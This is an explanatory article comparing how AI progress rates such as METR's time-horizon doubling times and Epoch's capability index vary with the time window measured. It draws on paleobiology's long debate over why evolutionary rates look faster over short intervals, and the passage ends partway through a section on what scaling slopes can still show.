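# Does the measured rate of AI progress depend on the time window used?

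## What is a rate of AI progress, and what is a time window?

The rate of AI progress is the change in some measure of AI ability divided by the time the change took. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that one such measure has a doubling time of 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024 (METR, 2026).

In that order, the figures appear to show AI speeding up, but they also come from shorter and shorter periods. Paleobiologists, who study evolution through fossils, find that evolution appears faster when they measure change in a lineage over a shorter interval. They have argued since 1983 over whether this pattern reflects how evolution works or is only a result of dividing by time.

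### Rates, logarithms and doubling times

If a quantity goes from Q₁ at date t₁ to Q₂ at date t₂, the simplest rate is (Q₂ − Q₁) / (t₂ − t₁). This works for a quantity that gains about the same amount every year but works badly for one that multiplies. METR's measure, which is in minutes, was 3.5 for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of November 2025. The average gain was about 117 minutes a year. Adding 117 minutes would multiply GPT-4's value more than thirtyfold but raise Claude Opus 4.5's by only a little more than a third.

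Logarithms get around this, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiples: going from 3.5 minutes to 7 counts the same as going from 160 to 320. The growth rate becomes

r = (log₂ Q₂ − log₂ Q₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

With logarithms to base 2, r is measured in doublings per unit of time, and 1/r is the doubling time. A quantity that grows at a constant rate is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a steeper line means faster growth.

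Dividing 365 by a doubling time in days gives the number of doublings per year. Raising 2 to that power gives the yearly growth factor.

| Counting from | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | about 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | about 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | about 17-fold |

The same change gives a different percentage in each column. If the doubling time falls from 196 days to 89, it is 55% shorter, but the growth rate is 2.2 times as high and the growth factor over a year is nearly five times as large.

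### Time horizon: tasks measured in human hours

METR's measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives an AI model a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a financial program by writing custom code for graphics chips.

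Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks first. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful human times, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

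Here t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. The size of β determines how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time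 on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A second benefit of the logarithmic scale is that the growth rate would not change if all the human times were too short by the same factor. Every horizon would be too short by that factor, but multiplying Q₁ and Q₂ by the same number does not change the difference of their logarithms. Real errors are less uniform, but when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts, the horizons rose by 28–47%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test for bias from stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which would make the error differ between short and long tasks and could change the doubling time too.

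The current version of the test has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests on one scale

The other main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which does not use human working time. It is published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends. The ECI gives each model a single score that combines its results on many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A single benchmark is of little use over a long period because early models score near zero on a hard one, later models score near 100% on an easy one, and at either extreme the test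 cannot show which models are better.

The way around this comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that belongs to the benchmark. This is the same curve that METR uses, except that the difficulty comes out of the AI scores themselves and not from timing people. The paper fitted all the C, D and α values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (Epoch AI now uses 41). Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both.

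The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The formula then gives scores on WinoGrande of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, a gap of ten percentage points. On an imaginary benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, the scores would be 38% and 63%. The percentages vary with the choice of test, but the difference in capability is 1.05 in both cases.

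The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predicted scores don't change if you add a constant to every C and D, or if you multiply every C and D by a positive number and divide every α by it. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so calling GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be meaningless. Differences are meaningful because, in theory, a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a step from 140 to 150. A rate on this scale is measured in points per year, without taking a logarithm.

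Analysts plot time horizon on a logarithmic axis and ECI on a linear one, and a straight line on either chart represents steady progress. The two measures roughly correspond. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and when ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the roughly 15 points a year that Epoch AI fitted to the best models after April 2024 would be about three doublings a year, or one every four months. Equal steps on the logarithmic axis may not be equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI models than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

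### Windows, endpoints and fitted lines

A window is the period over which someone measures a change. Lengthening a window means moving its start or end date, which also brings in different models and events. METR's three windows are nested because they start at different dates but all end with the newest model measured at the time. All three include the models of 2024 and 2025, so the three doubling times are not independent measurements.

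One way to get a rate from a window is to take its two endpoints and ignore whatever lies between them. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time horizon went through 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Now start instead from the updated GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes against the original's 3.5. The number of doublings hardly changes, but they now fit into 749 days, and the doubling time drops to 116 days. The whole difference comes from leaving out eight months at the beginning in which almost nothing happened. (An endpoint growth rate over a long window is always the average of the rates over its parts, weighted by their lengths.)

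Endpoint rates are also subject to the full error of both points. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Replacing the 320-minute estimate with 170 changes the doubling time from 151 days to 176, and replacing it with 729 changes it to 128.

The usual alternative is to draw a line through all the points. Kwa and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which picks the line

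log h = a + b · (release date)

that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible. The slope b is the growth rate. Every model in the window has some influence on it, and models far from the middle date have the most. METR's figure of 131 days since 2023 is a fitted rate of this kind, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and it falls between the two endpoint figures above.

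A fitted line reduces the effect of individual models that happen to score unusually high or low, but fitting one requires assuming that the growth rate was constant within the window. METR defends this assumption for the period from 2019 to March 2025, when an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. If the rate did change partway through, the line's single slope is a kind of average of the faster and slower parts, and changing the start date changes that average.

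The rate also depends on which models are included. Developers release many models that are smaller, cheaper or worse than the best one available, so studies of progress often use a frontier series, meaning the best result so far at each date. Epoch AI's analysis of ECI covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and only 17 of them set a new record. A frontier series never falls, and it tends to rise in steps. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.6 almost a year later. Over the next ten months, the record rose by nearly 16 points, to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1. The intervals around the two earlier scores are each more than 12 points wide, so the flat year may partly reflect measurement error. Still, a window covering only that year would give a very different rate from one covering only the ten months after it.

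### Why a shorter window might show faster growth

The choice of window affects forecasts. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, METR's three doubling times give horizons of about 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later. Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, faced this choice in January 2026, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra predicted 24 because recent growth might have been faster. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that is wide enough to be consistent with either the long-run trend or faster growth.

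The recent, shorter windows may give higher rates for three reasons, and more than one may apply. First, the difference may come from arithmetic and sampling. Dividing by a short time magnifies any error in the endpoints, and people may choose a start date because something striking happened just after it. Second, progress may come in bursts. A short window around a burst shows a high rate, while a long one averages the burst with the quiet periods on either side, even if the long-run speed has not changed. Third, AI progress may have accelerated, in which case the 89-day figure is closer to the present speed and the 196-day figure averages in earlier, slower progress.

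## What did paleobiologists find when they compared rates over different intervals?

Evolutionary changes that biologists have observed over a few years are at least thousands of times faster than typical trends in the fossil record.

### Darwins and haldanes

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the first standard unit for such rates, the darwin, in 1949. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years:

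rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt, with Δt in millions of years

A rate in darwins is calculated like the growth rate used for time horizons, but with natural logarithms instead of base 2. A trait that grows at one darwin doubles in about 693,000 years. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins, or 4% per million years, over intervals of 5 to 14 million years.

*Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) includes an example of a rate over a much shorter interval. Philip Gingerich, a paleontologist at the University of Michigan, compared the average height of his own generation, 170.7 cm, with that of his students, 171.6 cm. The natural logarithms of these heights are 5.140 and 5.145, a difference of 0.005. If a generation lasts 25 years, or 0.000025 million years, the rate is 0.005 / 0.000025 = 200 darwins.

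That is 5,000 times Haldane's rate for horses, for a gain of less than a centimetre. If it continued for 10,000 years, the average person would be more than 12 metres tall. (Gingerich does not claim that people evolved to be taller, since better nutrition could explain the gain.)

Haldane also suggested counting time in generations and measuring change against the variation within a population, because natural selection works on that variation. Gingerich named the resulting unit the haldane in 1993. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation, calculated on logged measurements. In the height example the standard deviation is 0.05, so the rate is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1 haldanes.

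### Fast over years, slow over millions of years

In a 1983 paper in *Science*, Gingerich compared evolutionary rates from data ranging from laboratory populations to fossils. The longest intervals were about ten million times as long as the shortest. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rates correlated strongly with interval length, and that the highest came from the shortest intervals. Later compilations show the same pattern, but many of them add to Gingerich's data, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

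In 1981 the biologist David Reznick moved guppies in Trinidad from pools with many predators to upstream waters with few. Their descendants evolved to mature later and at a larger size. In *The Paradox of the Visibly Irrelevant*, Gould puts the guppies' rates at 3,700 to 45,000 darwins, a unit of evolutionary rate, and those of major fossil trends at 0.1 to 1. Gould argues that evolution at the guppies' rates would have completed any fossil trend in a geological moment. Theorists therefore had to explain why fast change does not accumulate over time.

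The guppies show one way this can happen. The males finished changing within four years, while the females were still changing after eleven. If the males were measured after eleven years instead of four, the same amount of change would be spread over 2.75 times as long. The calculated rate would be 64% lower, even though the males had evolved just as quickly in the first four years.

Short intervals do not always give high rates. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* cites earlier surveys that found rates of 0.11 to 32 darwins for fossil vertebrates and 0 to 395,880 darwins for contemporary animals, some populations of which did not change at all.

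### The log-rate log-interval plot

Gingerich studies the pattern with a chart called a log-rate log-interval plot. To make one:

1. Choose two dated samples from a lineage and find the difference between their averages.
2. Divide the difference by the time between the samples.
3. Ignore the sign of the result, because negative numbers have no real logarithm, and plot the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval. (Pairs with no change drop out, since zero has no logarithm either.)
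4. Repeat this for many pairs, some close together in time and some far apart, and fit a line through the points.

The slope of that line is the scaling slope. It depends on how the difference between two samples grows with the time between them. Suppose that the typical difference is

D = k · tᵇ

where t is the interval and k is the typical difference over one generation. Dividing by t gives the rate R = k · tᵇ⁻¹, and taking logarithms gives

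log R = log k + (b − 1) · log t

The scaling slope is therefore b − 1. Three simple kinds of evolution have different values of b. In the examples below, a trait typically changes by 0.1 standard deviations from one generation to the next.

Under **directional change**, the trait increases by 0.1 every generation. The difference is 0.4 after 4 generations and 10 after 100. It is proportional to time, so b = 1 and the scaling slope is 0.

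In a **random walk**, the trait goes up or down by 0.1 each generation with equal probability. After two generations, the four equally likely outcomes are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. The typical difference (the square root of the average squared difference) is about 0.14 instead of 0.2, because the two steps cancel in half of the outcomes. It is 0.2 after 4 generations and 1 after 100. The difference grows with the square root of time, so b = ½ and the scaling slope is −½.

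Under **stasis**, the trait fluctuates around a fixed level. Two samples typically differ by 0.1 whether they are 1 generation apart or 100. The difference does not grow with the interval, so b = 0 and the scaling slope is −1.

| Interval | Rate under directional change | Rate in a random walk | Rate in stasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 generations | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
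| 100 generations | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Scaling slope | 0 | −½ | −1 |

All three traits change equally fast from one generation to the next, so the base-10 logarithm of each rate starts at −1. When the interval grows from 1 generation to 100, its logarithm rises by 2. The logarithm of the rate stays at −1 under directional change, but falls to −2 in a random walk and −3 in stasis, which gives slopes of 0, −0.5 and −1. Over 100 generations, the trait in stasis appears to evolve a hundred times more slowly than the one with a steady direction, because its ups and downs cancel.

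Actual slopes only approximate these values. Gingerich simulated a random walk and got a slope of −0.36 instead of −0.5, so the slope of a single series is a rough guide to the process behind it.

### What the slopes look like in real populations

A breeding experiment is a good check on the method because the breeder decides whether selection has a direction. The geneticist D. S. Falconer bred mice for 23 generations, selecting for high body weight in six lines and low body weight in six others, and choosing parents at random in six control lines. From these data Gingerich calculated slopes of −0.24 for the large lines, −0.15 for the small lines and −0.84 for the controls. As expected, the selected lines are closer to directional change and the controls are closer to stasis.

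The large lines did not reach a slope of 0 even though selection always favoured heavier mice. Their single-generation rates averaged 0.11 haldanes with a standard deviation of 0.385, so average weight often fell from one generation to the next. With the signs kept, the average rate was nearly the same over one, two or three generations. Ignoring the signs counts every fall as a positive rate, which inflates the average. If the single-generation rates followed a normal distribution, their average absolute value would be about 0.32, nearly three times the signed average. Over longer intervals, the rises and falls cancel out, so the inflation shrinks.

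Gingerich then made the same plot for four larger collections of data:

| Data | Intervals | Scaling slope |
|---|---|---|
| Selection experiments on mice and guppies | 1 to about 19 generations | −0.64 |
| Field and laboratory studies of recent evolution | Mostly tens of generations | −1.05 |
| Field mice collected in Michigan | Within about a century | −1.20 |
| Fossil lineages from 23 studies | Roughly 100 to 1 million generations | −1.02 |

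Rates were about 0.01 to 0.1 haldanes in the studies of recent evolution and ranged from about 0.01 down to a millionth of a haldane in the fossils. A slope close to −1 means the amount of change was about the same over short and long intervals within a collection. Single lineages can show this too. *Mammalian lineages in the Paleogene of Wyoming Montana* reports a slope of −0.923 for the fossil mammal *H. grangeri*, with a 95% interval from −0.798 to −1.041. That interval includes the slope expected for stasis and excludes those expected for a random walk and for directional change.

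Gingerich also extended the fitted lines back to an interval of one generation. The results suggest that wild and fossil populations typically changed by 0.2 standard deviations or more per generation, at least as fast as Falconer's mice under artificial selection. For the fossils this is a long extrapolation, since their samples are usually at least a hundred generations apart. For *H. grangeri* alone, the estimate is 0.23 standard deviations per generation, with an uncertainty interval from 0.06 to 0.87.

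Gingerich uses the limits on body size to explain how populations could evolve quickly yet change little over long periods. The smallest living mammal, a shrew, weighs about 3 grams, and the largest, the blue whale, about 100 tonnes. On a logarithmic scale they are about 100 standard deviations apart, so a lineage that changed by 0.1 standard deviations per generation in one direction would cover the whole range in 1,000 generations. Even lineages that changed size at random would spread across it in about 65,000 generations. Modern groups of mammals have existed for at least 10 million generations, so they have spent more than 99% of that time within limits they could already have reached. The calculation applies to body size in mammals, and Gingerich notes that other traits may have more room to change relative to the time available.

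### Body size over millions of years

The slope near −1 does not continue indefinitely. In *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) assembled nearly 8,000 data points on body size in mammals, birds and squamates (the group that includes lizards and snakes). The data came from historical studies, fossils and comparisons among species. They plotted the amount of change, rather than the rate, against time, which avoids dividing by the interval.

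Over intervals shorter than about a million years, body size changed, sometimes rapidly, but the changes stayed within limits and did not accumulate. Over intervals from 1 million to 360 million years, the differences grew with time. On a logarithmic time axis, the points form a narrow band that flares at the end. The researchers named this pattern after the blunderbuss, a gun with a flared muzzle. A member of the team, apparently Uyeda, wrote in a comment under Why Evolution Is True's *Want evolutionary change?* (2011) that the expected change after 50 years is about the same as after 500,000. If that is right, the rate measured over the longer interval is about 10,000 times lower.

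Other readers suspected that the logarithmic axis had created the shape. The researcher replied that the team had fitted its models to unlogged time. On an unlogged axis, the points would look like a random walk and the short intervals would be too compressed to see.

The best-fitting model combined small, bounded fluctuations with rare bursts of substantial change. A pure random walk produces a similar flare, but it predicts a normal distribution of differences at every interval. The burst model predicts that, over roughly 1 to 30 million years, some lineages will have changed greatly in size while others remain near their starting size. That prediction matched the data better, but the team did not rule out a random walk, and the two models become indistinguishable over intervals beyond 50 to 100 million years.

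The cause of the long wait is also uncertain. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that short-term fluctuations reflect local variation in conditions, while bursts reflect lasting shifts in the way of life to which a species is adapted. Populations in different places may adapt in different directions, and interbreeding would then keep the species near its old size. Jerry Coyne, the evolutionary biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True, was not convinced by this explanation and wanted the pattern tested on traits other than body size.

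More recent work partly agrees with these findings. *Three modes of evolution?* describes a slope of −1 in fossil time series that shifts towards −½, the value for a random walk, over still longer periods. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed 5,392 records of vertebrate body size from Uyeda and colleagues' data. They also found a break in how change accumulates with time, but no strong support for three distinct modes of evolution at different timescales. If the slope does change with the interval, a slope measured between 100 and 10,000 years cannot be used to predict how rates will compare between 1 million and 100 million years.

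### Genes, species and fossil diversity

The same pattern appears in other kinds of evolution. Harmon and colleagues review it for three:

- **Molecular change.** Biologists compare DNA from two lineages and estimate how often one chemical letter has replaced another. The estimates are highest for lineages that separated recently, but they level off after about two million years instead of continuing to fall.
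- **Traits.** These are the changes in size and shape that Gingerich and Uyeda's team studied.
- **Formation and loss of lineages.** Young groups of organisms appear to produce new species faster than old groups do. The fossil record shows something similar, with genera (groups of closely related species) appearing and disappearing at higher rates when paleontologists use shorter intervals.

Harmon and colleagues consider whether evolution is speeding up, but a general acceleration towards the present cannot explain why shorter intervals also show higher rates in data consisting only of fossils. In those data, a short interval can lie far in the past. Acceleration could explain the pattern in comparisons of living species, because those intervals all end today and the shortest are therefore the most recent.

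METR's three doubling times come from nested windows, so we cannot tell from them alone how much of the difference is due to the windows' length and how much to their dates. Comparisons between living species have the same ambiguity. Short windows from earlier years would help separate the two effects, much as old fossils do.

### Why unequal intervals do not give comparable rates

Gingerich concludes that rates over different intervals are not directly comparable, and that anyone who reports a rate should report its interval too. For instance, Haldane's 0.04 darwins is a rate for horses measured over millions of years, not a general speed of horse evolution.

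According to Gingerich, biologists have gone wrong by overlooking this and treating an average over geological time as the speed of evolution from one generation to the next. Two studies did this, in his view. One calculated that about one selective death per million individuals per generation would be enough to explain the change in fossil lineages. The other found that fossil mammals had evolved more slowly than they would have by chance alone. But a lineage that changed quickly in both directions would have the same low average as one that hardly changed.

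*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* reports an average of 4,709 darwins for 573 cultural rates and 3,187 darwins for 503 biological rates. The cultural average is about 1.5 times the biological one, but this does not establish that culture evolves that much faster, because the biological rates depend on the intervals over which researchers measured them.

Gingerich (2019), in *Temporal Scaling and Evolutionary Mode*, argues that rates can be compared fairly only if they share a numerator or a denominator. Biologists can compare how much two lineages changed in the same length of time, or how long each took to change by the same amount. They can also try to rescale rates to a common interval, but the result depends on the scaling slope. If the slope is 0, a rate over one year can be compared directly with a rate over seven. If the slope is −1, the one-year rate will be seven times as high even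 when the underlying process is the same. Harmon and colleagues warn that ignoring the interval leads researchers to "confuse the young with the fast". Individual rates vary so much, however, that a shorter interval does not always give a higher rate.

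## Does the finding describe evolution or only arithmetic?

Stephen Jay Gould answered Gingerich's 1983 paper a year later in the same journal. He called the link between rate and interval a "psychological and mathematical artifact" (quoted in Harmon and colleagues' review). The mathematical objection is that Gingerich plotted rates against interval length, and because a rate is a change divided by an interval, interval length appears on both axes. The psychological objection is about which changes people choose to measure. Biologists were still publishing new versions of both objections in 2025.

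### Plotting a ratio against its own denominator

*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) retells a story that the statistician Karl Pearson used in 1897 to describe the general problem. An imp shuffles the bones among many skeletons. A biologist then measures the leg bones in each skeleton and divides the lengths of the femur and the tibia by the length of the humerus. The two ratios correlate strongly, and the biologist takes this as evidence that the bones in each skeleton belong together. But the ratios correlate because both are divided by the same humerus length, so a short humerus makes both of them large.

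Something similar can happen with rates. Suppose two studies cover 1 year and find changes of 0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations, and two others cover 1,000 years and find the same changes. The amount of change doesn't depend on the length of the study, but the rates are 0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations per year in the short studies and 0.0001 and 0.0004 in the long ones. Multiplying the interval by 1,000 divides the rate by 1,000, so the scaling slope is −1.

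De Lisle and Svensson derive the general rule. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the two variables (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis (how widely it is spread). For a change d over an interval t, log(d/t) = log d − log t, so

scaling slope = Cov(log d − log t, log t) / Var(log t)

= Cov(log d, log t) / Var(log t) − 1

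= (slope of log change on log time) − 1

The b − 1 rule in the previous section was based on the assumption that change follows a power of time. This version holds for any collection of measurements, including one that pools unrelated species. If change is unrelated to time, the slope of change on time is 0 and the scaling slope is exactly −1.

The scaling slope is 0 only if change grows in proportion to time, and positive only if change grows faster. De Lisle and Svensson's simulations show that these conditions are hard to meet even when evolution has a steady direction. When the best value for a trait suddenly moves by five standard deviations, a population evolves quickly at first and then slows as it gets close, so longer intervals give lower rates. When the best value moves by 0.1 standard deviations every generation, the population starts slowly and speeds up until it follows at a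 constant distance, so longer intervals give higher rates for a while. Only constant selection in one direction gives the same rate over every interval. Almost any process would therefore produce a negative slope, so we learn little from finding one.

Dividing change by time also makes the relationship between rate and interval length look stronger than it is. A collection might have intervals that span seven orders of magnitude and changes that span two, both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and unrelated to each other. Variance is proportional to the square of the range, so interval length would account for 49 / (49 + 4), or 92%, of the variation in the logarithm of the rate. The points would lie close to a line, but the line would show only that change was unrelated to time.

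Change has clearly accumulated in AI time horizons, so they are not this extreme case. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was about ninety times that of GPT-4 in early 2023. Milder forms of the problem could still affect AI time horizons.

### Gingerich's defence

Gingerich knew the rule, and De Lisle and Svensson cite his 1983 paper for the result that change unrelated to the time interval gives a slope of −1. His later defence, in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, is that different processes give different slopes. In Falconer's mice, the lines selected for size had much shallower slopes than the control lines, whose slope was −0.84. The rates for all the lines were calculated by dividing change by time, so the division cannot explain the difference.

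Gingerich also simulated control lines whose weight changed at random, drawing each generation's change from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the changes in the real controls. The simulated lines had a slope of −0.55, close to the −0.5 of a random walk. The changes in the real controls therefore reversed more often than they would have by chance.

Gingerich interprets slopes near −1 as evidence of real limits on the forms that animals can take. For the control mice, the slope could also be due to chance. If a generation's average weight happens to come out too high, the next average will probably be lower, and the mice will appear to have reversed direction without evolving.

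### What a constant error does to a rate

O'Meara and Beaulieu think that errors of this kind produce nearly all of the pattern, across many kinds of evolutionary data. A biologist who compares two samples does not know their true averages, only estimates that include errors ε₁ and ε₂. The calculated rate is

rate = |(x₂ − x₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)| / (t₂ − t₁)

True change may grow with time, but there is no reason for measurement error to grow too. A dinosaur's leg is equally hard to measure whether it will be compared with a leg from 5 million or 50 million years earlier. Dividing the same error by shorter and shorter intervals gives a hyperbola, a curve that rises steeply as the interval approaches zero.

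For example, suppose a trait really changes by 1 unit per million years, and error adds 0.5 units to each measured difference.

| Interval (million years) | True change | Measured change | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.05 |

The true rate is 1 in every row. On a log-log plot, the measured rates fall with a slope of almost −1 over the shortest intervals and level off over the longest. Errors can shrink a measured difference as well as enlarge it, but these effects don't cancel over the shortest intervals. The calculation ignores the sign of the difference, so when the true change is tiny, an error in either direction looks like change.

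O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted the following formula to five published datasets:

rate = h/t + mt + b

The h/t term is the hyperbola, b is a constant rate, and mt lets the rate rise or fall steadily with the interval. The five datasets covered DNA substitutions, species formation, recent extinctions, and two collections of trait data, one from Gingerich and one from Uyeda and colleagues. In every dataset, the best fit included a hyperbola, which made up much of the fitted rate over short intervals. The other terms became important only over long intervals.

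They then separated each rate into its change and its interval, shuffled the changes at random, as Pearson's imp would, and divided them by the original intervals. A change in water fleas over one summer could be divided by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. They did this 100 times for each dataset, fitted the formula to the shuffled data each time, and checked how well the result predicted the real rates. For the 5,886 rates in Uyeda and colleagues' collection, a formula fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, while formulas fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

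The gap of 1.3 percentage points is statistically significant and comes mainly from the longest intervals, where real change had accumulated. Nearly everything the formula captured in the body-size rates remained after the shuffling had destroyed any connection between change and time. The shuffled DNA data did substantially worse than the real DNA data, though they still explained a fair amount.

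The test shows that change in these data is almost unrelated to time, but it does not show that measurement error is the reason. A trait in stasis that typically differs by 0.1 standard deviations over any interval t has a rate of exactly 0.1/t. Even if every measurement were perfect, it would fit the formula with h = 0.1 and both other terms at zero, and it would pass the shuffling test. Harmon and colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that the lack of a relationship between change and time does not show whether bad measurements or real biology is responsible.

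O'Meara and Beaulieu have some evidence of noise. Their copy of the body-size data contains 653 intervals with two or more rates, and the typical scatter among rates for the same interval was 59% of their mean. But they acknowledge that this figure does not separate error from natural variation, and rates for different species would vary even without error. The rates are also not independent, since Uyeda and colleagues' collection has more than 6,000 comparisons but only 1,684 distinct samples.

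Errors in dates can also make the plot of rate against interval slope downward. If a biologist thinks two samples are 1,000 years apart when they are really 2,000 years apart, the interval is halved and the calculated rate doubles. This moves the point up and to the left along a line with a slope of exactly −1. Harmon and colleagues expect this problem wherever dates are less certain than the amounts of change, which they think is very likely for traits.

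### Choosing which changes to measure

Gould's main argument, as Harmon and colleagues summarise it, was about which fossils are compared. Paleontologists treat two fossils as parts of one lineage only if they look sufficiently alike, so a lineage that changed enormously over a long period may drop out of the data, which makes rates over long intervals too low. O'Meara and Beaulieu describe a bias over short intervals. Scientists study water fleas over a summer because they expect change in that time, and they pass over the many animals in which they expect none.

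O'Meara and Beaulieu's simulation of new species shows how strong this bias can be. Each group begins with two species, and each species splits at a rate of 0.1 times per million years. After 1 million years there is an 82% chance that neither has split, which gives a rate of zero, but biologists seldom study groups that still have only two species. In any group that has split by then, the calculated rate is at least 0.33, more than three times the true one. After 50 million years almost every group has split, so leaving out the exceptions makes no difference. When O'Meara and Beaulieu left out the zeros, rates seemed much higher over short periods. The trend vanished when they put the zeros back and corrected a small bias in the estimates.

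Louca, Henao-Diaz and Pennell (2022), in *The scaling of diversification rates with age is likely explained by sampling bias*, looked for this effect in real family trees of living species. The median rate for groups 10 million years old was roughly four to eight times the median for groups 100 million years old. Much of the difference remained after they corrected for groups that were large enough to study only through luck. But some groups do produce species faster than others, and a young group usually has to be one of these to be large enough to analyze. When they simulated 10,000 trees, each with its own constant rate, and kept those with at least four species, the young groups again came out about seven times as fast as the old ones. They consider sampling bias a plausible explanation for the whole pattern but cannot prove it, because family trees built from living species leave out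 extinct groups.

Fossils do include extinct groups. Reijenga and Close (2025), in *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, compared two ways of using them to calculate how often genera of marine animals appeared and disappeared over the past 539 million years. The traditional method uses only the first and last known fossil of each genus. The newer one uses gaps in a genus's record across neighbouring time intervals to correct for fossils that nobody has found.

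| Method | Appearance of genera | Disappearance of genera |
|---|---|---|
| First and last fossils only | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Corrected for missing fossils | −0.16 | −0.11 (not significant) |

These figures are standardised coefficients, which measure how closely the rate follows the duration of a group, so they can't be compared with Gingerich's slopes. Squaring them gives the share of variation that duration explains, which falls from 27% to between 1% and 3%. When Reijenga and Close used equal time intervals of about 11 million years, weak but statistically significant trends of −0.18 and −0.20 remained after the correction.

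They also simulated 1,000 species with a constant chance of extinction. With a complete fossil record, short-lived and long-lived groups had the same rates. When each species had only a 50% chance of leaving a known fossil in each interval, the traditional method gave higher rates for short-lived groups, but the corrected method did not. This is probably because a group with a short history has few chances to leave fossils, so gaps in its record are easily mistaken for appearances and extinctions.

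In this study, Reijenga and Close counted events per interval and did not divide by the interval's length, so Pearson's problem cannot be the main cause of the trend they removed. Missing data can create the pattern even without this division, at least for the appearance and disappearance of groups. Their result does not apply directly to body size.

### What a slope can still show

In *Uncorrelated change produces the apparent dependence of evolutionary rate on interval*, Sheets and Mitchell (2001) agree with Gould on the mathematics. They examined seven published datasets and found that the strong link between rate and interval came from plotting a ratio against its denominator. In five of the seven, the amount of change was not significantly correlated with elapsed time.

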